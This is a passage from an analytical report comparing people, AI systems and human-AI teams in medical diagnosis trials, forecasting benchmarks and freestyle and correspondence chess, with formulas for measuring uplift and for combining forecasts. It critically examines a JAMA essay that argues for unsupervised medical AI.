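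Given the full scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition (1.45 to 2.13), which implies a rate of about 47%. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

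The 94.9% figure favors the models in one respect, because a model that lists many conditions has more chances to include a relevant one, while participants listed only 1.33 on average. The comparison is fairer for the question about the level of care, which allowed only one answer, and the gap there is much smaller.

Bean and colleagues then used the conversations to find out where the models' knowledge failed to reach users. In 16 of the 30 conversations they read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of these. Across all conversations, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model, well below their scores when given the full scenario.

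An even larger loss came when people wrote their final answers. About two-thirds of the conversations contained a relevant condition, but only about a third of the answers did. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were relevant. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

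Users and chatbots both contributed to these failures. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which did little to prompt the chatbot to mention anything else. Two others sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Trials with hundreds of people are slow and expensive, so some developers and researchers use a second model to simulate the user. Bean and colleagues tested this with 300 conversations in which GPT-4o acted as a patient with no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%. They did far better than real people at naming conditions and clearly better at choosing the level of care.

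Real people were no better at naming conditions in the scenarios where simulated patients did well, and for choosing the level of care, simulated and real performance were only weakly related. Subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated scores would therefore not make them accurate. Simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

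Models' scores on exam questions were also a poor guide to how well people did with their help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical licensing questions about a condition, while people who used it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

The simulated patients all came from one model and one prompt, so better simulations may be possible. But an uplift trial that replaced real novices with ones simulated this way would probably overstate U, and could misidentify which tasks the AI helps with.

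The four trials give very different values of U:

| Trial and task | Human alone | Team | AI alone | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024), diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 1.03 | 0.83 |
| Goh and colleagues (2025), management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI as second opinion | 75% | 82% | 87% | 1.09 | 0.94 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI as first opinion | 75% | 85% | 87% | 1.13 | 0.98 |
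| Bean and colleagues, naming conditions | about 47% | under 34.5% | 94.9% | about 0.7 | under 0.37 |
| Bean and colleagues, level of care | about 43% | under 44.2% | 56.3% | about 1 | under 0.79 |

U was lowest where the AI alone had its highest score. It also rose from 1.03 to 1.13 on the same six diagnostic cases, mainly because of how the doctors used the AI. A U close to 1 in an uplift trial may therefore mean that the model was weak, or that it was strong but participants used it badly.

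### The argument for AI without supervision

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, JAMA, August 2026) draws on results like these to argue that AI alone will soon provide better care than doctors who supervise an AI. The claim covers five cognitive tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. Emanuel and colleagues expect AI to be ready to do some of this work alone by 2030.

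Their argument starts from the claim that AI already matches or beats doctors at these tasks. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists much of the evidence. In 159 simulated consultations, graders approved of how Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE took a medical history 85% of the time, compared with 50% for physicians. OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. A Microsoft system solved difficult cases about four times as often as doctors did, but those doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a randomized trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

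The second step in the essay's argument is that once AI alone consistently outperforms doctors, a doctor who corrects it will tend to make the results worse. The essay bases this on the 2024 review and on results such as those of the first GPT-4 trial. It gives two reasons. People often reject advice from algorithms even when they know it is more accurate than their own judgement, and experts do so most. Doctors may also lose their skills as they come to rely on AI, which would make them worse supervisors.

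This second step is weaker. Most of the studies behind the first step compared AI with doctors but did not test the two working together. The gap in the diagnosis trial shrank from 16 points to between 2 and 5 when doctors used a better workflow, and the gap in the management trial was less than one point. The results for doctors are consistent with the more modest claim that supervision adds no measurable accuracy on vignettes, but they do not show that it must reduce accuracy.

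Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they think AI and doctors work best together there because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. This exception is uncertain, since Bean and colleagues cite a study in which AI alone read chest X-rays better than radiologists did, whether or not the radiologists had AI help.

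Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai Health and OpenAI. That is a reason to check how the essay selects its evidence. It sets aside a review of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. But as epocrates points out, GPT-4 and o3 are also out of date. Results from old models probably understate the essay's case, because current models are much better.

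Vignettes may have the opposite effect. To write one, someone has to interview the patient, examine them and decide which details to include. The AI then receives a clean summary of that work, which is roughly what the members of the public in the UK trial failed to provide.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an AI outperformed two experienced physicians at diagnosing patients from the actual records of a Boston emergency department. The AI had only the information available to the doctors at the time, but hospital staff had collected that information. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that Microsoft's system beat generalist physicians in a peer-reviewed study in October, though still in a simulation.

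The physician Vinay Prasad says doctors reacted angrily to the essay, though he thinks its central claim is entirely possible. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Axios for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that practising medicine involves more than performing a diagnostic test. His remark doesn't address who diagnoses more accurately.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects more directly that most of the essay's evidence concerns steps in the process of care, such as choosing a test or following a guideline. Hospitals have learned over decades that better scores on these steps do not always improve patients' health.

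### Results from working clinics

Two trials published in 2026 support Ranji's point. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers at two Nigerian clinics saw 660 patients. These workers have a three-year diploma and often treat people where there is no doctor. They wrote a care plan for each patient, received comments on it from a language model, and revised it if they wished. A physician then examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment. The physician later compared the two versions of the health worker's plan. For 491 of the patients, the physician did not know which version came first.

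The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read a sample of the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. Someone who has only the notes can check whether a plan makes sense on paper, but can't tell what the health worker missed. Uplift trials in which experts grade written plans may overstate improvement for the same reason.

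The health workers did not filter the advice well. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient. On tests and prescriptions, these were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's choices as towards them. The workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. So poor information from the health workers was only a small part of the problem.

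A larger trial in Kenya measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomized 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without an AI that checked their records during the consultation. They enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which means no effect.

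Clinicians with the AI did write better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. An earlier study of a nearly identical tool in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), also found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. Treatment failure was rare in both groups, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit to patients. Simulations suggested that researchers would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospitalization.

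The Kenyan trial also shows how experienced users respond when an AI warns them of a serious mistake. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most severe alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Because the advice was usually good, most of these unjustified responses were probably due to under-reliance. The Nigerian health workers had the opposite problem, because much of the advice they received was not worth following.

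Neither trial tested the AI alone. The closest to such a test with real patients is *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), in which AMIE interviewed people with urgent complaints at a primary-care clinic and suggested possible diagnoses. Its diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors, although it had no access to medical records.

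Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected a mistake or filled a gap in up to six. Google's parent company funded the study, which had no control group. A direct test of the JAMA essay's claim would give some patients an unsupervised AI and others an AI with a doctor in charge, then compare their health. Liability, regulation and payment rules make such a trial hard to run.

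## Forecasting: people, models and averages of the two

In the medical trials, a doctor's final answer reflected both what the doctor knew and how well the doctor weighed the AI's advice. Forecasting makes it easier to separate the two. A person and an AI can each give a probability for the same event without consulting each other, and a formula can then combine them. If the combined forecast is more accurate than either one, the person knew something useful, even if they would have made the AI's forecast worse by adjusting it.

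### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the bank cuts them and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

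Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes in an 80% chance and says so can expect to score 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Claiming certainty would raise the expected score to 0.20, because the forecaster would score a full point the one time in five that the bank held rates. Since lower scores are better, U and S must be inverted here, so U becomes the human's error divided by the team's error.

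Superforecasters are people who consistently predict events better than the average of a large crowd. They are rare, and knowing a subject well is not enough to become one. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which describes an AI forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, notes that experts often forecast poorly in their own field.

### AI alone against superforecasters

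In 2023, GPT-4 did not do significantly better in a forecasting tournament than someone answering 50% to every question would have. To track progress since then, the Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The institute releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half are based on data series, and one example is whether a swimmer will still hold a world record in a month. The other half come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, and from similar forecasting sites. One of these "market questions" was whether anyone will set foot on Mars by 2030.

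The institute collected its human forecasts in July 2024. Alur and colleagues report that, on those questions, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.111, the best AI system in the original ForecastBench paper 0.133, and the general public's median forecast 0.145. Lower scores are better, so the AI was ahead of the public but clearly behind the superforecasters.

By October 2025 the gap was smaller. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gave the superforecasters a score of 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a score of 0.101. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts, but the institute had switched to a score that adjusts for question difficulty, so the 2024 and 2025 figures are not comparable. On the new scale the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and a linear projection had them matching the superforecasters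 in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

AI systems reached that level a little earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models, so its score reflects a lot of elicitation. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

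That does not prove they are equal. The p-value for the difference was 0.41 for Cassi's system and about 0.15 for the xAI and DeepMind entries. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied within days with *Not So Fast*. Its main objection is that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores date from a single exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally do better in teams that discuss and revise. The company also thinks the answers to many of the questions are too easy to look up. One of the market questions was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

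The institute had already conceded part of this. No current AI system has answered the same questions as the superforecasters, so the institute compares them indirectly, using older models that share questions with both. It says this extrapolation grows less reliable over time, and it promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that a new round with the same design would repeat the same faults.

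Another objection is that someone who enters many systems will eventually get a lucky one. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 ForecastBench entries against market prices, which are hard to beat because they pool what many traders know. It found that 442 entries did significantly worse than the market and, after correcting for the number of tests, none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and without the correction both beat the market by more than chance would easily explain. Dominus argues that leaving out the correction is fair for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That argument is weaker for Cassi, because the institute had chosen it for its high rank on the same leaderboard.

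A further problem is that the institute shows the market prices to many of the AI systems. Bastani and colleagues disclosed in 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. A model that copies a good price will score well without forecasting anything. Good Judgment complained that the July report did not say whether the new leaders were copying prices.

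Dominus's figures are partial evidence against this complaint. The superforecasters had seen market prices too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. On the institute's 100-point scale for market questions, where higher is better, a forecaster who copied every price would score about 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so both probably added something to the prices. The institute told Dominus that it compares entries with the market price on the day forecasts are due, ten days newer than the price forecasters were shown. Copying the older price therefore earns no credit. Most entries would still have scored higher if they had copied it. The institute's own basic models averaged 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 they would get for always forecasting 50%.

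The newest comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Its human scores are more recent than those in the July report, which *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still relied on for ForecastBench in mid-November 2026. In each season of the Metaculus tournament, ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots at about the same time. They can discuss the questions with each other, and Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots. The ten bots they are compared with qualify on a separate set of questions, which limits the advantage of a lucky entry.

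The score for a yes-or-no question that resolves yes is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability). A negative average means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave what happened a probability 18% lower than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was 0.3%, far too small to tell apart from luck (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The best professionals still had a slight edge as individuals, with four of the ten ranking above every bot.

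These results address the complaint about old human scores and also suggest parity, but they mostly concern questions that resolve within a few months. Alexander reports that about a year earlier AI had done much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

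### People who forecast with an assistant

The main controlled experiment on AI-assisted forecasting is much older than these results. For *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues analysed forecasts from 991 of the people they recruited through Prolific in November 2023. Each person predicted six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December.

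The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of three chatbots. Two ran on GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time. One had instructions based on the habits of superforecasters, such as starting from how often similar events have happened. The other had instructions to be overconfident and to ignore such base rates. The third chatbot, used by the control group, ran on an older, weaker model and had instructions not to give forecasts. The researchers gave the control group this chatbot instead of no AI so that everyone would put in a similar effort.

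The answers were quantities instead of probabilities, so the researchers measured how far each forecast was from the truth and put the six questions on a common scale. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the biased one (28% lower). If the control group stands in for people without AI, U is 1.31 and 1.39 respectively.

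Surprisingly, the biased assistant helped as much as the good one. When the researchers asked both for direct forecasts, the biased one was less accurate on every question. Its forecast for the number of commercial flights was 46% too high, while the good assistant's was less than 4% off. Yet people who used the biased assistant had the smallest errors on that question, so they clearly did not just copy its answer. Perhaps they rejected numbers that looked wrong, or benefited from discussing the problem with a chatbot. A single question about Bitcoin also strongly affected the averages. Without it, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%.

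Nobody can calculate S from this experiment, because Schoenegger and colleagues reported the assistants' direct forecasts only as percentage deviations from the truth, not on the scale they used to score people. Like a standard two-arm uplift trial, the experiment therefore lacks an AI-only score that can be compared with people's scores.

There is little evidence on assisted forecasting with current models. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Kanis and colleagues in which people who used a language model thought about business decisions differently but did not necessarily predict better, especially under time pressure. For superforecasters who use AI, there is mostly opinion. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues for combining superforecasters with AI over using either alone, but the company has a commercial interest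 in that conclusion.

It is getting harder to compare people and AI separately because good forecasters already use AI. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that top forecasters use it to find information and supplement their own analysis. He thinks the open question is how much human supervision AI forecasters still need. If the Metaculus professionals work this way, their near-tie with the bots partly compares human-AI teams with AI alone.

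### Averaging instead of advising

In all these experiments, the AI advises and a person decides what to do with its forecast. The alternative is to collect the person's forecast and the AI's separately and combine them with a formula.

Suppose a person and an AI each forecast two events, and both events happen:

| Forecaster | Event 1 | Event 2 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 90% | 50% | 0.13 |
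| AI | 50% | 90% | 0.13 |
| Average of the two | 70% | 70% | 0.09 |

The person and the AI were equally accurate overall, but each was unsure about the event the other got nearly right. Because the Brier score squares errors, averaging improves the worse forecast's score on each event by more than it harms the better one's, so the average beats both forecasters. If both had given the first event 90% and the second 50%, averaging would have changed nothing.

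The same idea works when one forecaster is better than the other, provided that the weights are right. Let H be the human's Brier score, A the AI's, and w the weight on the human's forecast. The score of the combination is:

w²H + (1 − w)²A + 2w(1 − w)C

C is the average product of the two forecasters' errors. Like overlap in the trust model described earlier, it is high when they tend to be wrong about the same events in the same direction. Giving the human a small weight improves the AI's forecast whenever C is lower than A, however poor the human's forecasts are, though a poorer forecaster should get less weight. The best weight for the human is (A − C) / (H + A − 2C).

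Take an AI that scores 0.10 and a weaker human who scores 0.14, with C = 0.08. The best weight on the human is 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25:

| Weight on the human | Brier score of the combination |
|---|---|
| 0 (AI alone) | 0.100 |
| 0.25 (best) | 0.095 |
| 0.5 (simple average) | 0.100 |
| 0.75 | 0.115 |
| 1 (human alone) | 0.140 |

A person who sees the AI's forecast and moves only a quarter of the way towards it scores 0.115, worse than the AI alone. A formula that combines the same two forecasts, with a quarter of the weight on the human's and three quarters on the AI's, scores 0.095. In practice C is rarely close to zero, because some of what happens is unforeseeable and both forecasters miss it.

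Alur and colleagues tested this kind of combination with market prices, which mostly reflect human judgement. They used 1,610 forecasts about politics, economics and technology. The AI scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. A weighted average that gave the AI a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either (S = 0.111 / 0.106 = 1.05). They scored each forecast with weights fitted to the others, so the improvement does not come from choosing weights after seeing the answer.

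In that test the AI was the weaker source. A second test, on 76 market questions from ForecastBench, is closer to pairing a weaker human source with a stronger machine. The market scored 0.096, where lower is better. The AI scored 0.085 when it could search the news but not see market prices, and 0.075 when it could see them. Adding the market price again by formula made the result slightly worse, at 0.079, probably because the AI had already used it. So the weaker source helped here, but with the AI setting its weight.

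*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a self-published preprint from Vaticinus Research, covers 25 rounds of ForecastBench and finds that leading models' forecasts consistently added close to no information to the market price. Superforecasters added far more in the one round with public data. The result for models conflicts with that of Alur and colleagues, perhaps because their AI system searched the news repeatedly and combined ten forecasts for each question, while many ForecastBench entries are models with simple instructions. If the preprint is right about people, human forecasts would be especially worth including in an average.

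Simple rules are also hard for a machine to beat. On ForecastBench questions, the plain average of ten forecasts from Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.114. When they asked a language model to read all ten and choose the best, the score worsened to 0.119. When they asked it to write its own final forecast, it scored 0.117, still worse than the average, because it gave outliers too much weight. The only version that beat the average, with a score of 0.1125, could search for more evidence and changed the average only when it was highly confident.

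But a rule can also give the wrong weights. A team of all 274 bots in the summer Metaculus tournament scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for a team of the top ten, because weak bots counted as much as strong ones. Voting has the same weakness. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule in which a person and an AI decide independently and a second person breaks any tie. On six datasets, two of them about geopolitical forecasting, the rule was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed at least 28% fewer human decisions. If the people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, the rule is right about 81% of the time, more often than either. But if the AI is right 90% of the time, the rule is right only 87% of the time, because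 two people can outvote the AI.

Averaging requires answers that a formula can combine, such as probabilities rather than written plans. Setting good weights also requires a record of past forecasts with known outcomes. These requirements limit how far the method could apply to the open-ended tasks in misuse trials.

Averaging also depends on people and AI making different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns that if many people consult the same AI, their errors could become more alike, which would make the crowd's average less accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this effect and found no consistent sign of it, but their participants had a much weaker model and less reason to defer to it.

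Weighting human and AI forecasts differently can't correct an error they share. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI then solved one. Any weighted average of two 5% forecasts is 5%, which gives a Brier score of 0.90.

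## Chess: human and computer teams since 1998

The record of how human-AI teams perform as the AI improves is longer in chess than in medicine or forecasting. A chess engine is a program that calculates possible sequences of moves, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move with the best prospects. In 1985 Garry Kasparov, who became world champion that year, played 32 chess computers at once and beat them all. In 1997 he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue. In 2010 he wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that a $50 program for a home computer could crush most grandmasters.

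Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating system. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, and the gap between two ratings predicts the stronger player's average score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−rating gap / 400))

Two players with equal ratings are each expected to score 50%. A player rated 100 points above the opponent is expected to score 64%, and a player rated 400 points above is expected to score 91%. Engine ratings come from games against other engines, so an engine's 3300 is not on the same scale as a grandmaster's 2600, as Nastasio (2018) points out in *Talking modern correspondence chess*.

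Kasparov organised the first match between human-computer teams in León, Spain, in 1998. He and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each had a computer and an hour for each game. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. With computers, they drew 3–3. Kasparov attributed the change to both players being able to check their calculations by machine, which cancelled his advantage in tactics. Ten games are too few to prove his explanation, and nobody tested the engines alone.

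### Freestyle tournaments

Some engines played alone in the "freestyle" tournaments that the website Playchess hosted from 2005 to 2008, where entrants could use any engines, computers and human advisers they liked. The favourite in 2005 was Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, but neither of the two versions that entered reached the quarter-finals. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, only the version with some human intervention had any chance of qualifying, though it also had twice as many processors.

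The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire rated 1685 and 1398. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they had three ordinary computers, and that some of the grandmasters in the tournament were rated about 1,000 points higher than they were. Without computers, a player rated that far below an opponent would score about 0.3% of the points.

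The two amateurs described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually narrowed each decision to three moves or fewer, split these between them, and compared different engines' evaluations of the most promising lines. They had studied which kinds of position each engine evaluated incorrectly. In the decisive game of the final, they chose an opening that Stephen had already tested in hundreds of engine games.

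Kasparov concluded from their victory that a weak player with a machine and a good process can beat a strong computer, and can even beat a strong player who has a machine but a worse process. His evidence was thin, because the amateurs won only one game of the final and drew the other three. They were also weak only at playing without computers, which is what their ratings measured, and freestyle chess rewarded their knowledge of openings and engines. But the claim that process matters is plausible, and doctors with GPT-4 also did better with a structured workflow.

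Engines did better in the next tournament, in early 2006. ChessBase's *$16,000 up for grabs in computer-assisted play* (2006) reports that the engine Rybka won the main round with 7.5 points out of 8, without its operator intervening. A team using Hydra won the final. Players had less time than in 2005, and the organisers then lengthened the games again to relieve the pressure on the human players. Whether teams beat engines therefore depended partly on how much time they had.

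Teams also benefited from time to prepare. In 2007 a 32-processor machine playing alone came first of 112 entrants in a qualifying stage, according to *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) by Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster. It finished only sixth in the final, which the team of Vasik and Iweta Rajlich won, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Nickel later wrote that teams did best in finals where everyone played everyone, because they could prepare for each opponent. In qualifying rounds they learned whom they would face only shortly before the game.

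### Judging the moves instead of the results

Tournament results depend on the opponents and on luck. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the quality of the moves. He used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to analyse the games to a fixed depth. For each entrant in each event, he calculated how often their moves matched Stockfish's first choice and how much, by Stockfish's evaluation, their moves worsened their position on average. He also adjusted this average error for players making larger errors when one side is already ahead.

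Regan compared 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 with almost exactly as many by engines playing each other in the same years, so if the two groups were equally good, each should have about half of the top places. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places for matching Stockfish's moves, but slightly less than half of the top places for smallest average errors. So the freestyle entrants matched Stockfish's moves more often, but their average errors were no smaller.

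The matching score may overstate how well the teams played. A team that follows the consensus of several engines will probably agree with another engine more often than a single engine would, even if the people contribute no chess knowledge. An earlier version of the study had a more direct bias, because Regan used Rybka to judge the moves and many teams had also used Rybka. Regan switched to Stockfish for this reason.

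His method has other limits. The judge rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, far less than the players did, so it could count a deep and correct move as an error. Regan argues that a weaker judge can still detect differences in average quality. The freestyle data also include entrants who let an engine play alone, which makes the comparison between teams and machines less clear, and some of the engine matches allowed more thinking time than the freestyle games. The study suggests that freestyle entrants were about as good as the best engines of the period and perhaps slightly better, but it does not show the overwhelming superiority that Kasparov described.

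### How the gap closed

In a 2014 tournament, teams of humans and computers played against engines working alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives the results after 18 of 29 rounds. Teams had played 96 games against engines, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. They scored 56% of the points, equivalent to a lead of about 40 Elo points. Teams had the white pieces, and so the first move, slightly more often, and correcting for this lowers their score to about 54%. If the two sides were equally strong, a split at least as uneven as 24 wins to 13 would occur by luck about one time in ten.

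The teams won 24 games, 20 of them with White, and Nickel concluded that their advantage came mainly from the opening. One privately developed engine on very powerful hardware scored evenly against them, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws. The people on the teams lost time operating the software and sometimes made mistakes doing so, while an engine playing alone could calculate throughout its opponent's thinking time.

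In one game from the tournament, a player missed a winning attack because his engines rated the position as a draw. In later tests, Stockfish took three minutes to find the winning move from the original position. When someone entered the first few moves of the attack by hand, it took about half a minute to rate the position as a probable win. A person who suspects that a line is promising can therefore save an engine a lot of calculation, but this advantage may not last, because a faster computer or a better engine can do the same calculation without the hint.

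By 2017 the teams' lead had disappeared. An engine entered under the name Zor won a freestyle tournament that spring. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a participant named Ozymandias calculated performance ratings after 20 rounds. Zor had 2600 and the three best regular teams had 2589, 2588 and 2587, a difference far too small to be meaningful after so few games. He had earlier put the draw rate at 89%, and had set aside several wins that resulted from lost connections or blunders, mostly mouse slips. Some entrants switched between playing as a team and letting the engine play, and the organisers' labels were not always right.

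In an interview that chess24 (2017) published during the tournament, Kasparov maintained that a person with a set of programs was still better than the strongest program alone, if the operator was good enough. He added that a great operator need not be a very strong chess player.

### Correspondence chess

People have more time to contribute in correspondence chess, where players can spend days on a move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and players need them to compete at the top. Its 32nd world championship final began in 2020 and ended in October 2022. The American Jon Edwards won, and his American Chess Magazine article, *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023), gives the results.

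Each of the 17 players played every other player once, and 119 of the 136 games were draws. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. The other 16 drew 116 of the 120 games they played among themselves, or 97%. Four players tied for first with two wins and 14 draws each, and Edwards won the title on a tiebreak of 68.25 to 68.

Results like these make it very hard to tell whether the people contribute anything. Suppose one side is clearly better, in the sense that it wins two-thirds of all games that are not drawn. The more draws there are, the less its advantage shows:

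| Share of draws | Stronger side's score | Elo gap | Games needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 120 | about 70 |
| 60% | 57% | 47 | about 175 |
| 89% | 52% | 13 | about 640 |
| 97% | 50.5% | 3 | about 2,300 |

The last column gives the number of games needed for an 80% chance of a result that luck alone would rarely produce. A player who won 3% of games and never lost would still draw all 16 games of a final about 61% of the time.

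This is a ceiling effect. Once both sides defend well enough to draw, further improvement barely changes the score. S would be close to 1 whether the people added nothing or found better moves that the opponent could still draw against. Judging the moves, as Regan did, could reveal smaller differences, but only with a judge that could reliably recognise better moves than the ones these teams played.

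### Do people still add anything?

Edwards says they do. In his view, engines calculate brilliantly but plan badly when the pawns are locked in place and a good plan may take dozens of moves. In one game from the final, the engine gave more than ten moves the same score, so he chose his own plan and used the engine to check it. The game lasted 119 moves but ended in a draw.

His best example is a 2017 win against the reigning Russian correspondence champion, Evgeny Lobanov. Edwards had prepared a move that appeared to lose a piece, and engines still rejected it after days of calculation. When he started them from a position a few moves later, their analysis showed that the move won. As in the 2014 example, the human helped by directing the engine to a line it had rejected. One game cannot show how often this happens, and newer engines might find the move unaided.

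Wolff Morrow, a former US correspondence champion, agreed that copying an engine's choices would not take anyone to the top, and told Nastasio that he had used the same computer since 2008. But he expected this kind of chess not to last much longer, because players would soon be able to choose safe openings and never lose.

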